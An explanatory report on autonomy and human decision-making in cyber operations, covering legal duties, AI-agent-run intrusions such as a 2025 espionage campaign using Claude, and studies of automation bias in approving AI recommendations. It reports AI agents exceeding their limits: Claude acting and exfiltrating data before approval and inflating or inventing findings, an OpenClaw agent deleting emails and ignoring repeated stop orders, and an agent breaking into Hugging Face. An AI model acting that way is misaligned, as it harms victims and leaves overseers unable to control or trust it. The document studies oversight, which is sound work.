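# Human and machine decisions in cyber operations, and the legal duties that assume a human decides

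## What is autonomy in cyber operations, and which legal duties assume a human decision?

A cyber operation uses computers and networks to protect, spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems and whatever those systems run. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police carry out these operations for states, and companies do so mostly to guard their own networks. Software has always done much of the work. It now also makes many of the choices that an analyst or officer used to make one at a time, such as which alert to treat as an intrusion, which machine to cut off and which weakness to exploit. Much of the law on these operations developed on the assumption that a person judges the facts before acting.

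Cyber operations differ in where they take effect. A defensive operation takes effect on the defender's own network, as when a bank's firewall drops traffic from a suspicious address. An offensive operation takes effect on somebody else's systems, as when saboteurs reprogram the controls of a uranium plant. In active defence, the defender responds to a hostile operation by acting on the machines it comes from. Since 1 October 2026, Japan's police and Self-Defense Forces may break into an attacking server and disable it before damage occurs, as the broadcaster TV Asahi reported in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). Until then, Japan had mostly responded after a victim discovered the harm. One senior figure in the administration likened the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases.

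Officers can do all this by hand. If the defender's software does it unprompted, it is an automatic counter-attack, or hack-back, meaning a response to an intrusion that takes effect on systems outside the defender's own network.

Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that these labels carry no formal legal weight. The word "defensive" can also mislead. An offensive tool is usually built for one operation, so lawyers can study its target and likely effects beforehand, but a defensive system that reaches into foreign networks has to deal with whoever attacks, by whatever route. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, likewise finds automatic hack-backs legally harder than planned attacks.

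### Control in advance

Engineers use "autonomy" in a more modest sense than ordinary speech, where an autonomous person sets their own course. Tim McFarland's chapter on autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume defines it as a system's ability to achieve goals that its operator gave it earlier, without continuing instructions from outside. Haataja adopts much the same definition. An autonomous cyber capability is therefore software that pursues a goal set by people without their direct or real-time control.

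Both writers argue that this is a form of control, which people exercise before the software runs instead of while it runs. McFarland imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of a certain type of database and one conditional instruction. If a system on the network matches the description, the weapon connects to it and damages it; otherwise it keeps searching. The developers chose the targets and the conditions for attack, although the weapon appears to an onlooker to choose its own targets. The instruction stayed in memory until the weapon found a match.

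Nothing in that example learns, so some computer scientists would not call it autonomous. In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reserve the word for agents that learn from their surroundings and come to depend less on their designer's knowledge. Haataja sets that requirement aside because the law is mainly concerned with effects. A fixed script that wipes a hospital server does the same damage as a trained model that wipes it.

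Learning makes software's behaviour harder to foresee, which somewhat weakens the idea of control in advance. Software that adapts can generate working rules that no programmer wrote and that its operator may never see. McFarland answers that the operator intended the learning process, so whatever rules it produces still represent the operator's intent. That works well enough for assigning responsibility, but it is less convincing as an account of what anyone had in mind. An operator who tells a learning system to disable a network may have no view about the particular server it targets, and several legal duties depend on the operator having one.

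Autonomy also comes in degrees, with no agreed threshold. A thermostat has a little of it, and so, on some accounts, does a land mine. The degree can differ between functions of one system. For example, a cyber weapon might search for targets unaided but wait for a person's confirmation before damaging them. The degree can also change over time. A NATO research group, whose 2019 report Haataja describes, proposed a defensive agent for military platforms such as drones. If jamming cut a drone off from its operators, the agent would find and destroy hostile software largely on its own. A description of such a system as "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the function and the time.

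### From a firewall rule to an agent

The degrees form a rough ladder, and the human contribution thins out towards the top.

A firewall rule is at the low end of autonomy. A firewall sits at the edge of a network, compares each piece of traffic with criteria someone has entered, and allows or blocks it. A person has made one judgement about a whole class of traffic, and the software applies it millions of times.

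A response playbook combines several such steps. The software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A certain type of alert might trigger a scan, a block on the sender and a restore from backup, in an order the security team set in advance. Tanel Tammet's chapter in the same volume describes banks that automatically cut off outside parties whose behaviour looks dangerous. They sometimes cut off harmless ones, so they keep adjusting the threshold.

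Higher up are tools that choose among responses. Some intrusion prevention systems assess whether activity is malicious and then reconfigure the firewall or strip out infected files. Mayhem, a program from the company ForAllSecure, went much further. In August 2016 it won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US military research agency DARPA held for machines alone. Seven finalists ran for nearly twelve hours on an isolated network. Mayhem decided which of its own flaws to patch and which to leave, which rivals to attack, and with which exploits. Its makers had settled the aim and the method of weighing options, but none of those individual decisions. (The organisers of a neighbouring contest for human teams then invited it in, and it came last of fifteen.)

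The most autonomous systems are agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. A person supplies a goal and perhaps some limits, and the agent works out the rest, including how to map the network, where to get in, and what to do after a failed attempt. Haataja described this as a coming development, in contrast to most existing capabilities, whose makers needed detailed knowledge of the target network in advance. Operators have since used agents this way, among them the group that ran a 2025 espionage campaign with Anthropic's model Claude. The person who launches an agent may understand the objective thoroughly but know almost nothing about the agent's individual acts.

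### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known autonomous cyber capability, is older than any of these agents. This malicious software, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, came to light in 2010 and targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the frequency settings that control the centrifuges' speed, while the infected computers appeared to the plant's staff to be working normally. According to Haataja, it physically damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Its developers had servers through which they could have steered it, but the plant's computers had no outside connection, so no one was directing Stuxnet when it reached the centrifuges. The developers had instead written all its instructions into the code beforehand, including how to spread, how to recognise the right equipment and when to act.

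That moment depended on a great deal of human work. According to a reconstruction by researchers at the security company Symantec, which McFarland quotes, the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents, perhaps stolen, and a replica of its control equipment for testing. Five to ten core developers may have spent six months on the job. Someone obtained digital certificates from two companies so that the files would look legitimate, and someone, possibly an unwitting contractor, carried the infection inside. Stuxnet also spread to computers in other countries, which its makers had not intended, but it did no damage there because its destructive part worked only against the configuration at Natanz.

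Stuxnet's autonomy was fairly unsophisticated because it followed predetermined rules, but it operated with very little human supervision. Discussions of autonomy often conflate complexity with freedom from supervision, although the two vary separately.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human supervision refer to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the software cannot carry out an act until that person approves it. The point where the operation stops and waits for approval is called an approval gate. A person is on the loop if the software acts by itself while the person can watch and stop it. A person who can do neither is out of the loop, as Stuxnet's makers were once it was inside Natanz. An advanced agent that must ask before every command has a person in the loop, however sophisticated its planning. A decision-support system differs from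 these arrangements in that it analyses and recommends but leaves the act itself to a person.

The labels simplify how people and software divide decisions. In the range McFarland describes, software may list options for a person to choose from, recommend one, or start acting but allow a short time for an override. It may also finish the task and report afterwards, or not report at all. McFarland adds that one system can occupy several positions in this range at once, for different tasks.

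Speed makes the middle position doubtful, because some cyber defences must respond within milliseconds. Liivoja and Väljataga observe that an operator who second-guessed such a system at every step would probably defeat its purpose. Yet the experts interviewed for a joint report on autonomous cyber defence by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute wanted operators to be able to redirect or terminate the system. They also wanted logs of its actions and reasons, which could help to show afterwards that the actions were lawful and proportionate. A stop button is useful in an operation that lasts for hours, but not against a single act that is over before anyone can read the alert. The log of such an act would record a decision in which no person took part.

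### Who must judge what, and when

Two bodies of international law use similar words for different things. One governs whether a state may resort to force. The United Nations Charter prohibits force between states, with an exception for self-defence against an "armed attack", which most states take to mean only the gravest uses of force. The other is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how the parties fight once a conflict exists. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A state lawfully defending itself can still carry out an unlawful attack, for instance by shutting down a power grid in a way that harms civilians far out of proportion to the military gain.

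"Proportionality" has different meanings in the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. In self-defence, it limits the defensive response as a whole, measured against the armed attack and what is needed to end it. In the law of armed conflict, it applies to each attack and weighs expected harm to civilians against the anticipated military advantage. That law defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers it an open question whether an operation that disrupts systems without physical damage qualifies. If it does not, the duties specific to attacks do not apply to it.

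Much state hacking does not amount to a use of force. If it breaches international law, the injured state may take a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, meant to make the responsible state stop or repair the breach. Domestic law adds conditions for government agencies and companies that vary widely by country.

| Duty | Who owes it | What someone must judge | When |
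|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality in attack | The state, through those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack | Whether expected civilian harm is excessive against the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Before the attack, and again if the facts change while it can still be stopped |
| Precautions in attack | The state, through those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack | Whether the target is military; which feasible means and timing would spare civilians; whether to call the attack off | From planning until the attack ends |
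| Necessity and proportionality in self-defence | The state that suffers or imminently faces an armed attack | Who is responsible; whether the operation is grave enough; whether anything short of force would stop it; how much force is enough | Before the first use of force, and for as long as force continues |
| Conditions for countermeasures | The injured state | Whether another state is responsible for a breach; whether the response is in proportion to the injury and stays short of force | Before acting, normally after a demand to stop; the measure must end once the other state complies |
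| Warrant or other approval for state hacking | The agency that applies, and the minister, judge or other authority that approves | Whether the intrusion has a lawful aim and is necessary and proportionate; which systems and actions it covers | Before the intrusion, and again on renewal or a change of scope |
| Company duties of care and authorised access | The company, and in some cases its managers or staff | Whether it has permission to enter or alter a system; what harm is foreseeable; what precautions are reasonable | Before deployment, during operation and after an incident |

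Some rules of international law apply regardless of anyone's state of mind. Haataja argues that a state uses force when it releases software with sufficiently destructive effects abroad, even if a programming error caused those effects. If Stuxnet had accidentally wrecked machinery in a third country, that would also have been a use of force. By contrast, a state breaches the ban on intervention in another state's affairs only if it intends to coerce. For rules that depend only on effects, autonomy raises the risk of a breach but does not change the legal test.

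The duties in the table require an assessment, and a harmless outcome does not show that anyone made one. Software cannot owe these duties. In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, the ICRC says that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, and that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use a system, not on the system itself. Whether that obliges a person to decide each act is contested.

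Stuxnet's makers could have made such an assessment. They knew the plant's equipment and had probably rehearsed on a copy of it, so they could form an expectation about the software's effects on the centrifuges and on any other computer it might reach. Suppose instead that a commander sends an autonomous agent to disable an enemy's supply network. Three days later, the agent finds a server that nobody knew about, which also dispatches ambulances, and shuts it down within a second. The commander did not have this information when weighing the operation, and the agent, which did, owes no legal duty. The law depends on what someone expected, knew or weighed, and there may have been no such person when the agent acted.

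## Where does the human decision end in real operations?

A commander who sends an agent to disable an enemy's supply network has chosen the goal. Five other decisions remain: which servers to target, how to attack them (which weakness to exploit, and what to do once inside), when to act, how extensive the effects should be (whether ambulance dispatch goes down too, and for how long), and when to stop. People can hand any of these six decisions to software and keep the rest. They can keep a decision by making it before launch or at an approval gate during the operation.

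The split between human and machine decisions matters because different legal duties depend on different decisions. Proportionality in attack depends mainly on the targets and the extent of the effects. A countermeasure has to end once the other state complies, so somebody must follow events closely enough to stop it. A person who picks every target but cannot halt anything may be able to meet the duty of proportionality but not the duty to end a countermeasure.

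### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most detailed public account of such a division of labour is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it considers Chinese and state-sponsored, using its model Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. The operators had built a framework that gave tasks to several copies of Claude, connected those copies to mostly open-source hacking tools and tracked progress across days.

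People chose the organisations to attack. Once an operator had entered a target, Claude mapped its network and looked for weaknesses without further guidance, often on several targets at once. The framework then stopped at approval gates, where a person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to get deeper into the network, and the final choice of which data to take and keep. In its summary of the case, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work between those points on its own.

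People set the goal, chose the victims and, at least formally, decided the extent of the theft. Claude chose the individual machines and accounts and nearly all of the method. It also set the pace from moment to moment, at its peak making thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later.) The operators could stop a run by withholding approval at a gate. Between gates they could presumably have shut down the whole operation, but nobody can veto individual requests at that speed. Anthropic eventually stopped the operation by banning the operators' accounts.

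Human approval also came later than the word "gate" suggests. In one of the two sequences that Anthropic sets out step by step, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and confirmed through a "callback" that the code worked. A person reviewed the findings and approved exploitation only after that. A callback normally means that the victim's server has responded to a test, so Claude had probably already made a machine inside the target do something before anyone approved an intrusion.

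In the other sequence, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords), created a backdoor account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. The person approved the "final exfiltration targets" only after Claude had done all this, including copying the data. That order would matter a great deal to an agency that needs permission before it enters a system, though it may not matter to a spy.

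### Minutes of review, hours of work

Anthropic reports that Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting the flaw, while the person spent two to ten minutes. For the database sequence, it reports two to six hours for Claude and five to twenty minutes for the person. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, the person accounted for 3 to 4% of the combined time in the first sequence and 4 to 5% in the second.

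The reviews and runs may not pair up that way. A two-minute review after a four-hour run would bring the human share below 1%, while a ten-minute review after a one-hour run would make it 14%. Anthropic estimates human effort at 10 to 20% overall, which is higher than the paired figures. The company does not explain how it measured effort, and the two sequences do not include target selection.

People who spend little time on an operation may still exercise much of the judgement in it. A judge, for example, can properly sign a warrant in ten minutes if the application is honest and complete. Here, though, Claude wrote the findings that the operators reviewed, and it frequently overstated them and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic says that the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully,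 which is hard to reconcile with a two-minute review, long enough to read a summary and perhaps try one password. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would also do the most damage in this setting.

### What outside experts doubted

Several security specialists thought Anthropic had claimed too much or shown too little. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* collects some of their objections. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces others could use to recognise the same attackers. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the case but pointed out that nobody outside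 Anthropic knew how often humans had to intervene, how reliable the model's output was, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered part of this by telling CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs. He also acknowledged that people did a good deal of the work. They built the framework, which was the hardest part, and Claude did not test a target's systems until a person had reviewed its list of them. Klein estimated that the job would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, and said the company had called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because it needed a human operator.

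The doubts apply more to the 80 to 90% figure than to the existence of the gates, which Klein's account supports. All the numbers cover only what happened on Claude, because Anthropic could see nothing else. It would not have known if an operator tested a password by hand or spent an afternoon arguing with a superior about a target. The review times are best read as a rough guide to how long people spent at the gates, and they may miss deliberation elsewhere.

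### Later cases, with fewer gates

By the following year, this way of working had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes suspected state spies, extortionists and a lone political activist running similar campaigns. The degree of autonomy varied widely, even within one operation. In a Russian espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets, a person made each targeting decision, but agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access tokens with nobody involved.

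A Chinese-speaking group with at least two undergraduate members used software agents to search for new vulnerabilities and collect public military documents while the operators were away. The operators returned mostly for the break-ins.

Criminals apparently delegated more to AI. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, often gave the AI a general goal, such as getting data out of a broad set of victims, and let it inspect each system and continue until it finished. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate customers' accounts in about 34 hours. Anthropic notes that the operators of such campaigns may very often not have understood the individual systems they stole from. People across these cases were still heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing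 results and turning them into money. Less supervision did not necessarily mean more harm, since several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step.

Google's researchers have since reported an intrusion in which, according to Google, no human was in the loop at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which the researchers named "exploit_agent". It compares widely used software before and after the maker issues a security fix, infers what flaw the fix repaired, writes an attack and launches it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. As far as the published description goes, the software maker's announcement of a fix triggers the system, so no attacker chooses the day of the attack.

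People still built that system, supplied its access keys and decided what it was for. "Without a human in the loop" describes the intrusion, and the earlier choices may have been quite specific. If someone gave the system a list of French websites, a person selected the victims. If it found them by scanning for unpatched software, nobody did. Otto's account is compatible with either. (In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at particular targets.)

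Other recent reports establish that such attacks are happening but don't show which decisions were made by humans and which by machines. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, mentions a mass exploitation campaign that criminals completed in six hours. They had installed a framework of several autonomous agents on an organisation's compromised cloud systems. Switzerland has confirmed its first five cases of attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four of the attacks succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure.

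### A substation that defends itself

Attackers can usually wait for human approval, but defenders may have less time. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario. Software monitoring an electricity substation's control network detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, which disconnect equipment during an electrical fault. It scores the event as a high-confidence threat. Within milliseconds, it isolates the affected parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys.

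No operator approves any of this as it happens. Yazdinejad and colleagues call this problem the "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than the human judgement, authorisation and accountability procedures that regulation assumes. If the isolation later contributes to a blackout, a regulator may find that no person cut off the substation's network at that moment. Responsibility would be spread among the people who designed, bought, configured and supervised the software. The effects might also cross a border, since neighbouring countries' grids are often connected.

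Current systems may do less than the phrase "machine-speed defence" suggests. Yazdinejad and colleagues write that automatic actions in a substation would typically be limited to the network, and that changing the relays' protection logic or operating physical switches would need human authorisation. Most of today's defences run on fixed rules and prepared playbooks, with some adaptive tools in constrained settings. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe systems that select responses without a person as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

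The gap also depends on which step of an attack the software has to stop. A malicious command can trip a relay at once, before a person can respond. But the intrusion before it may take hours, as it did in the campaign that Anthropic's users ran against their targets, and a defender who notices it early has time to ask someone. Yazdinejad and colleagues offer no measured case in which waiting a minute for approval brought down a grid. Their argument is sound for the last step of an attack but weaker for the earlier steps.

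Of the six decisions, the utility's engineers settle the goal and the permitted methods. They also settle part of the extent of the effects by barring the software from the relays and switches. The software decides which segment to cut off, which permitted response to use and when. An operator can reconnect the segment only after the isolation has taken effect. The human decisions about the isolation all come before the event. They may still be more specific than those of the spies of 2025, because the engineers know their own network and can review each permitted action. The spies approved acts as they went along, inside networks they knew largely from Claude's reports.

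### How specific was the instruction?

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) provides a scale for comparing such cases. Its authors built the scale for the narrow question of when a civilian hacker loses protection from attack under the law of armed conflict by taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance requires, among other things, that the civilian's act either cause the harm in one step or form an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does. A civilian who gives an agent a goal and then leaves it alone seems to do neither, and so would count as an indirect participant, as weapons manufacturers do. Saito, Godsoe and Phan think this result defeats the purpose of the rule.

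They measure how much a person has decided before the software starts. Their examples, simplified here, all concern fuel supplies to an enemy's forces.

| Level | What the person fixes | What the software chooses | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully specified | Target, method and each step | Nothing of substance | Run this exploit on this computer at this time to shut down the fuel control program |
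| 2. Method-specified | Target and type of method | The particular technique | Use this type of break-in on this computer to shut down the program |
| 3. Target-specified | Target | Method | Take over this computer and disrupt its control of the fuel |
| 4. Scope-specified | A site or class of targets | Which computers, and the method | Disrupt fuel distribution at this base |
| 5. Goal-specified | The objective | Sites, computers and methods | Disrupt the fuel supply of this military network |

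The level depends on the instruction, not the software, so the same agent can run at Level 2 one day and Level 5 the next. Approvals given during the run do not count towards the level. Saito and colleagues treat them separately and expect them to protect less as systems get better at producing and framing the options people see.

On this scale, the 2025 espionage campaign is at Level 4 because an operator named an organisation and Claude found the machines and the ways in. The gates let people make decisions later in the operation, but they don't change its level. The loosest of the ShinyHunters instructions, which covered a broad set of victims, come close to Level 5. Google's exploit_agent is at Level 5 if it found its own victims and at Level 4 if somebody listed them. Stuxnet operated independently inside the Iranian plant, but it was near Level 1 because its makers had specified which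 equipment to look for and what to do to it.

The substation does not fit on a single level. Its engineers have restricted the methods, which suggests Level 2, but they let the software choose which network segment to isolate and which outside address to block, which suggests Level 4. The levels are ordered on the assumption that people give up control of the method before control of the target. Attackers tend to do so, but defenders often give up control of the target first, because they can plan a response in advance but not the route an intruder will take.

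The top levels of the scale are also hard to tell apart. The main example in Saito and colleagues is a hacktivist who directs a team of agents to attack the network of a Russian military logistics provider and then leaves them to act on their own. They place this at Level 5. But the hacktivist has named the provider, which looks a lot like setting a scope, and that would make it Level 4. The difference matters because they consider Level 4 contested but manageable under the existing rules, and Level 5 the point at which the rules break down. A named organisation is a target if it has one building but closer to a scope if it has forty, so a lawyer would need to know which it was before relying on the assigned level.

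The scale also covers only some of the six decisions, namely goal, target and method. Timing appears only in the Level 1 example, and no level treats the extent of the effects separately. An order to shut down one fuel control program on one computer is very specific, but it leaves open how long the pumps stay off and who else depends on them.

A human's ability to stop an agent can also fail, independently of other controls. Saito and colleagues describe an incident from February 2026 involving OpenClaw, a framework that private individuals use to run agents. A user asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest which emails to delete, without acting on its own. While condensing its record of the conversation to save space, the agent lost that restriction and started deleting emails. The user repeatedly told it to stop, which had no effect, and finally had to terminate the process.

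## Does approving a machine's recommendation count as deciding?

An approval gate guarantees only that the software waits for a person's approval. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators spent two to twenty minutes with Claude's reports before approving. They may have made a decision in that time, or they may have just clicked to approve.

To make a real decision, a person needs at least four things: information that does not come only from the machine, time to use it, the competence to understand it and the power to refuse. Someone who sees only the machine's summary has no reason to ask about hospitals if the summary leaves out the one on the network. The power to refuse requires more than a "reject" button, because an analyst whose manager counts closed alerts per hour is penalised for using it. A Social Science Research Council primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology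 laboratory has a similar list for people who oversee AI agents: they need to know the system, see what it does, control it and intervene in time.

One way to check for all four is to ask whether the person would probably have rejected the recommendation if it had been wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in the recommendations. People also make mistakes unaided, so a missed error doesn't prove that the person wasn't thinking. The most useful experiments therefore include a group that works without the machine.

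### Security analysts

The best evidence from cyber work is a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own agent for sorting suspected phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files). In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked alone. A second saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. A third received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an agent existed. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue, a false alarm and a false all-clear, with plausible reasons attached.

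When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working alone. The agent's false alarm had no clear effect. Of the analysts who saw it, 54% accepted it, but 48% of the unaided analysts also thought the email was malicious, and the difference could be due to chance.

These analysts were professionals who were free to disagree with the agent, and they could check every email's screenshots, full text and list of links. But Bono paid them partly for speed and told them, accurately, that 95% of the agent's all-clears were right. Agreeing without much checking was therefore a sensible way to save time, even though catching a phishing email earned four times as many points as correctly clearing a safe one. It also made them likely to miss the phishing emails among the 5% of all-clears that were wrong.

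Bono concludes that people should not review the all-clears, and the product already closes those emails automatically. That may be good policy for email, but it also amounts to admitting that human review of the all-clears was adding little.

This result is less reassuring than it looks for someone approving an attack. A request to attack resembles an alarm, which Bono's analysts did not accept blindly, but it usually also includes all-clears, which they were weakest at checking. An example is a statement that no civilian service depends on the server.

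Other evidence from security work is mostly practitioners' own accounts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. Most valued language models for routine work such as reports but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. As they delegated more, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks that nobody would notice. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a ten-month study of 45 analysts who used a language model mainly to interpret technical data and polish their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

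SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* describes a survey by the professional association ISC2 in which 89% of respondents said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, and 65% were spending more time deciding when to trust them. So analysts know that the recommendations can be wrong. Bono's analysts also knew this, because he had given them the error rates.

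*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* notes that trust studies grounded in security operations remain limited. There seems to be no comparable trial of people who approve an intrusion or counter-attack.

### Cadets and aircraft

The closest experiment from national security involved identifying aircraft, not cyber operations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

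On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. The experiment can't show whether they distrusted the machine or just preferred their first answer.

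Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also, reasonably, more willing to switch answers when they read that the system had been tested extensively. However, every participant had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who opens a list of recommended targets has no earlier answer to defend, so these figures may well understate automation bias in actual targeting.

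People can also make bad decisions when they override a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the system's output.

### What programmers approve

Most of the data on how people approve agents' requests comes from programmers, because they have used agents longest. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to approve each command, and let an automatic check decide instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users had been approving 97% of these requests.

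That number alone means little, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. An officer whose approval could kill someone would surely read more carefully. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

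Users treated plans differently, rejecting 39% of the whole plans Claude proposed. Many of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than danger in the plans, but they suggest that people engage with a question they can understand.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a web browser, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. If that holds for cyber operations, time spent on the plan would be more useful than the same time spent clicking through individual requests.

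Skilled users seem to reach a similar conclusion by themselves. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), 17 experienced developers described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. These habits suit programming, where most mistakes can be undone, but they offer less protection when a single command can shut down somebody else's power supply.

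Checking is also harder than it feels. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects that passed all the supplied checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often only by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look again. Cases that ended in a fix took 10.8 minutes on average, and misses took 5.8. This doesn't show that five more minutes would have prevented the misses, since repairing a defect takes time. Skill seems to have mattered, since self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience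 with AI agents made no difference.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments of tissue samples. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A screen designer who requires a written justification for refusal but only one click for approval therefore influences the decision.

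All these borrowed figures may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for the bias came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Bono's trial is an exception to this pattern, since his analysts were professionals doing familiar work.

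### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem makes itself worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer." Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so people have to supervise it while it runs. They must follow a long, fast and partly unreliable stream of machine-written text while answering one request after another, and under that load they fall back on quick impressions. Because the agent does the work, they also lose practice in the skills they would need to spot a mistake, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. Developers may then treat each careless approval as a sign of success and train the next model on it, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

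The claim about fatigue looks right, and the falling refusals among Anthropic's testers support it. The claim about lost skill is weaker. Much of the evidence comes from people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays or code. It suggests that people get worse at tasks they stop doing, but not that supervising causes the decline. An analyst who still investigates some alerts by hand might supervise for years without losing much skill. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential".

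There is also some evidence that people improve. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. The study covered a single session, so it doesn't show what happens after three years in the job.

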